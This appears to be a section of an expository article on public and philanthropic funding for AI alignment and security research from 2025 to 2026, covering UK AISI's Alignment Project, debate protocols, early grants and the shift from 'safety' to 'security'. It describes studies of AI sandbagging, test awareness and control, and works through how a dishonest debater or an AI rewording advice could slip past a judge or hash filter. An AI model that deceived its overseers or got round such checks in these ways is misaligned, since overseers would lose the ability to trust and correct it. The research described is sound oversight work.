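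Claude's progress at Galois supports Dalrymple's judgement that AI would learn to write proofs without ARIA's £18 million, but only in part, because the cancelled laboratory was also supposed to train AI to model the physical world. The same reasoning raises a problem for ARIA's new plan. If the AI companies' own models learn to verify ordinary software, a public agency will add little by funding the same work. ARIA's teams will have to prove harder properties of software that important services use, and then get those services to adopt the verified software.

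## Grant calls addressed to many disciplines, and safety renamed as security, from 2025

ARIA also helped fund a second British programme, the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the government's technology department. AISI launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million. Other backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, an American non-profit.

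Earlier promoters of AI safety had mostly restated their problems for one field at a time and then looked for funding. AISI already had funding when it wrote a separate version of the problem for each discipline and let researchers apply from within their own fields. The UK government's official notice, *The Alignment Project*, welcomed researchers "who may have never considered this topic before".

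The sum was large for the field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

### One problem, many versions

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* contains two questions, both about AI that might act against people. One is how to stop such a system from endangering "our collective security" even if it tries to, and the other is how to build systems that don't try. NSF's 2023 call did not obviously cover this kind of risk.

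AISI then advised readers to skip to their own field. It wanted complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires, to find guarantees for methods of supervising AI or prove that some can't work. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* treats the AI as a strategic agent and alignment as a matter of incentives. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* is about why a model that does well on its training objective may still act unsafely in a different setting. One forum user called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad" in *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*.

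AISI presented the call differently to people already in the field. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a post on LessWrong, it said it had deliberately chosen areas that the safety community underrated. It also admitted that many of the alignment questions were about one technique, called debate, because its own staff and collaborators had worked on it. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, had led the 2018 paper that proposed debate. The research AISI explained to other disciplines in most detail was therefore research it was already doing. This is unsurprising, since AISI had to know the work well to explain it, but a theorist who worked through the list would be extending AISI's own programme.

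In August 2025, Irving also recruited among users of the proof assistant Lean, inviting them to a meeting in London (Irving 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*). When one of them asked, "Why complexity theory?", Irving replied with a link to the agenda.

### Debate restated for complexity theorists

Training an AI usually means rewarding good answers, which is difficult when people can't tell whether an answer is good. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges.

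Suppose an AI reports the total of 1,048,576 payments in a company's accounts, and the auditor has time to look up only one.

1. The first AI states a subtotal for each half of the list. The auditor checks that the two add up to the reported total.
2. The second AI picks the half it thinks is wrong.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half. After 20 rounds a single payment is left, and the auditor looks it up.

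If the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false in every round, so the second AI can trace the error to a payment that doesn't match the books. An honest first AI can't lose if the total is true.

In general, let *x* be the question, *y* the proposed answer, and *v* the judge's verdict on a debate in which the two sides make arguments c₁, c₂ and so on in turn. The first side can win if

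∃c₁ ∀c₂ ∃c₃ … ∀c₂ₙ: v(x, y, c₁, …, c₂ₙ) = accept

A debater can force a win if it has an opening argument and can then answer every possible reply until the judge accepts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that if the judge is a fast algorithm and the number of rounds grows polynomially with the size of the input *x*, debate can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the same judge could check only answers that have short proofs. A complexity theorist can find this result interesting without having any opinion about superintelligence.

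The accounts are an easy case because the second AI can find the wrong half by adding. A dishonest debater might instead offer an argument with thousands of steps and a flaw that nobody could find in a reasonable time. In 2025 Irving and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate* to deal with this. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones. The estimator only has to say how likely each one is to be true, and the prover picks one to examine further.

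According to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the theorem for this method shows that in equilibrium the prover's claims are correct most of the time. But the estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the proof that a suitable estimator exists uses an algorithm that takes exponential time. The argument must also be stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't overturn its conclusion. AISI turned these conditions into research problems: reducing the computing power the estimator needs, finding a faster algorithm or proving that none exists, and looking for a better definition of stability.

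Stability depends partly on having several independent pieces of evidence. If each of five pieces misleads the judge 20 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority will mislead the judge only about 6 percent of the time. If all five share one source, a majority will still mislead the judge 20 percent of the time. AISI points out that human judges' biases are highly correlated, so asking more judges may not help much.

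Another problem on the list concerns tasks with many acceptable answers. An AI that gives research advice could always choose plausible advice that leaves an opening for later misbehaviour. AISI wants a restriction on the content of the advice that the AI can't get around by rewording. It would not be enough to accept only text whose *hash*, a scrambled code computed from the text, begins with a set pattern. If the pattern is ten bits long, each rewording has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching it, so the AI could keep its preferred advice and try about a thousand phrasings.

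The translation keeps much more of the original concern than the 2015 letter did, and AISI explains why nearly every problem matters for safety. Research is most likely to drift from that concern in how it treats the judge. In the theorem, the judge *v* is a fixed procedure, whereas a person makes systematic mistakes that an AI could learn to exploit. AISI lists this as an open problem, but it is only one of ten on debate protocols, and a theorist could publish a tighter bound on the estimator without addressing it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* makes a related criticism, that research on supervising AI should put learning at its centre. A proof that a winning strategy exists doesn't show that training will find it.

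### The first 60 grants

In February 2026, UK AISI announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60. Staff helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their "theory of change", so the translating continued after people had applied. OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined by then, bringing the total to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project. OpenAI, whose models the research might criticise, was one of the larger funders, giving £5.6 million.

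The table sorts seven of the 60 projects by field and by how directly they relate to the call. AISI or the winners' institutions described these seven in announcements. Each project appears under the field whose methods it uses. Its link to the call is direct if a successful result would itself be about AI that departs from people's intentions, and indirect if relating the result to such AI would take a further step.

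| Project | Methods | Subject | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Machine learning | An AI whose hypotheses a second, less agent-like component checks | Direct |
| Test awareness | Machine learning | Whether models can tell that they are being tested | Direct |
| Mechanism and information design | Economics | Rules and incentives for advanced AI | Direct |
| Designing Human-AI Interactions | Economics | Misalignment, robustness and trust | Direct |
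| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Mathematical modelling | How training could produce a catastrophically misaligned AI | Direct |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Statistics | The data an AI needs to reflect people's honest preferences | Indirect |
| Precision optimisation | Optimisation | A training method with more predictable results | Indirect |

The details of the two Stanford projects on misalignment and preferences come from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, and those of the second economics project come from TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). Seven publicised projects can't give reliable proportions for all 60, since institutions would tend to advertise the ones that fit the call well, but they show that economists won money for work on misalignment itself.

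The project on test awareness comes closest to Bostrom's warning about a machine that behaves well only while people can stop it. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen (2026) said its grant would fund five full-time researchers on the project for two years.

Precision optimisation looks more like existing work with a new purpose. One of its leaders, Eva Silverstein of Stanford, had already helped develop the training method. The project will test whether the method can steer a model towards aligned solutions, and whether it can speed up training and improve performance. If it improves only speed and performance, AISI will have funded research that makes AI more capable.

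Scientist AI belongs to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, though AISI says expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

AISI's published criteria for the shortlist were relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. They did not include whether the work would have happened anyway. But according to UK AISI's *Grants*, proposals to the institute's smaller Challenge Fund should "offer research that would not otherwise occur without this funding".

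### Results so far, and a second round that did not open

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. A single round can pay for a few years of work, but a young theorist would be unwise to rely on it for a career.

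The first results date from autumn 2026. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who lead the first economics project in the table, published *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) with Andrew Koh. In one of their models, an AI may be *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below its ability. The designer knows neither how capable the AI is (how many actions it can take) nor how biased it is (how far its aims differ from hers). If more capable AIs are less biased, she can do as well as if she had known both. The more worrying case is an AI that is both highly capable and badly biased. The paper also considers using a weaker AI to discipline a stronger one. AISI's announcement had described work on how AI adapts to its users and what it should remember, so the paper is closer to the question in the call than the announced work was.

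Another paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), acknowledges funding from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. It is about an extra training stage meant to improve alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic had also been studying this stage that year, so in this case public money went to a topic that insiders had already taken up.

The version written for complexity theorists has attracted some notable people, including Mario Szegedy, who co-wrote a 2026 debate paper with Irving and has twice shared the Gödel Prize, one of the highest honours in theoretical computer science. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which the Australian government funded, cites both that paper and the one by Bergemann, Koh and Morris. Debate theorists and economists were therefore reading each other's work within months of the first grants, an early sign that a shared agenda can connect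 the fields it attaches to.

### Schmidt Sciences changes a name

Schmidt Sciences had already tried a narrower approach. Adams (2025) reported in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* that its new AI Safety Science programme would give $10 million to 27 projects. The projects stayed mostly within computer science. Judging by their titles, 12 are about AI agents and five about attacks, cybersecurity or privacy. Ten titles mention safety or alignment. One project is titled "Formal Verification of Software". Kang's project, on how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks, was related to his existing work.

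By August 2026 Schmidt Sciences was presenting the programme as *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*. The new name is milder than the old one, but the agenda has moved closer to the fears that started the field. Its aims include forecasting misalignment and overseeing AI with superhuman abilities, and Schmidt Sciences describes misalignment as the "unifying lens" of the agenda's introduction.

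### Safety becomes security

AISI had changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Days earlier, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told an international summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the renamed institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study the criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the exclusion of bias.

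AISI's remit clearly shrank under the Safety Conception that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, which covers harms of any kind, but it hardly changed under the Catastrophic Conception, and AISI launched its alignment fund five months later. The institute also kept much of the old vocabulary. Its grants page pairs "safety" with "security" almost throughout, and in October 2026 it still described its goal as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial".

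The language of security also made it respectable to discuss AI turning on its makers, which is now described as a threat to "our collective security". In statements published by UK AISI, two of the project's advisers praise its search for provable guarantees in nearly the same words, but for different reasons. Andrea Lincoln says a solution must withstand "optimization pressure", which is roughly how alignment researchers describe an AI's search for loopholes. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer, says AI is an attractive target for attackers, so the two can support the same research while worrying about different adversaries.

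The American government was more hostile to the old name. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he built the centre's remit around it. CAISI would test AI for "demonstrable" dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign systems, and oppose burdensome regulation abroad. The old institute had also tested models for cyber and biological risks, so some of the technical work continued.

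A year later CAISI was helping with AI Forge, a research programme that DARPA and NSF developed together. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that many problems that matter for national security have no immediate commercial use, so industry neglects them. NSF's grantees had made much the same case for safety research in 2025. According to DARPA (2026), the programme's challenges came from a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. AISI had written its agenda for academics, but for AI Forge companies and agencies agreed on the problems before universities offered to work on them.

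The programme covers interpretability, adversarial robustness, and control of AI systems. Safety researchers had promoted all three, and NSF had excluded research on adversaries from its 2023 call. But DARPA's *AI Forge* also says the research could help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. NSF quoted one of its officials as expecting it to "propel advancements in AI capabilities for the benefit of U.S. national security".

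In 2022, Oliver Habryka worried that respectable safety research might convince governments that AI was worth racing for. AI Forge doesn't show that this happened, because the US government had plenty of other reasons to race, but it does show that a government can want interpretability to make weapons and intelligence tools more useful, which Hendrycks's rule about capabilities was meant to guard against. AI Forge projects are also shorter than NSF's earlier safety grants, which ran for three or four years. *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, by the consultancy EverGlade, puts the projects at about $750,000 to $3 million for up to a year.

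### Do researchers change their words?

Funders changed their language in 2025. In March, Wired reported that new instructions to the US AI Safety Institute's outside partners no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and instead called for work on reducing "ideological bias".

There is less evidence about the researchers themselves. Winners of Alignment Project money described it in several ways. The ELLIS Institute called its subject "AI safety and security". In Canada, where the national institute still has "safety" in its name, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) used the older term, "safety". Amii (2026), whose researchers lead two of the four Canadian projects, wrote of "trustworthiness and security". Press offices probably chose most of these words. Showing that researchers had adapted would require comparing the same people's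 proposals from before and after 2025 to see whether their methods changed along with the vocabulary.

AI Forge shows how the pressure might work. Before inviting proposals, the agencies asked each university for a single account of its relevant expertise. CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* asked staff to respond if their existing work "aligns with the program's focus areas". Someone who had studied robust classifiers for years could truthfully respond, and the university would then describe the same research to the government as a contribution to national security.
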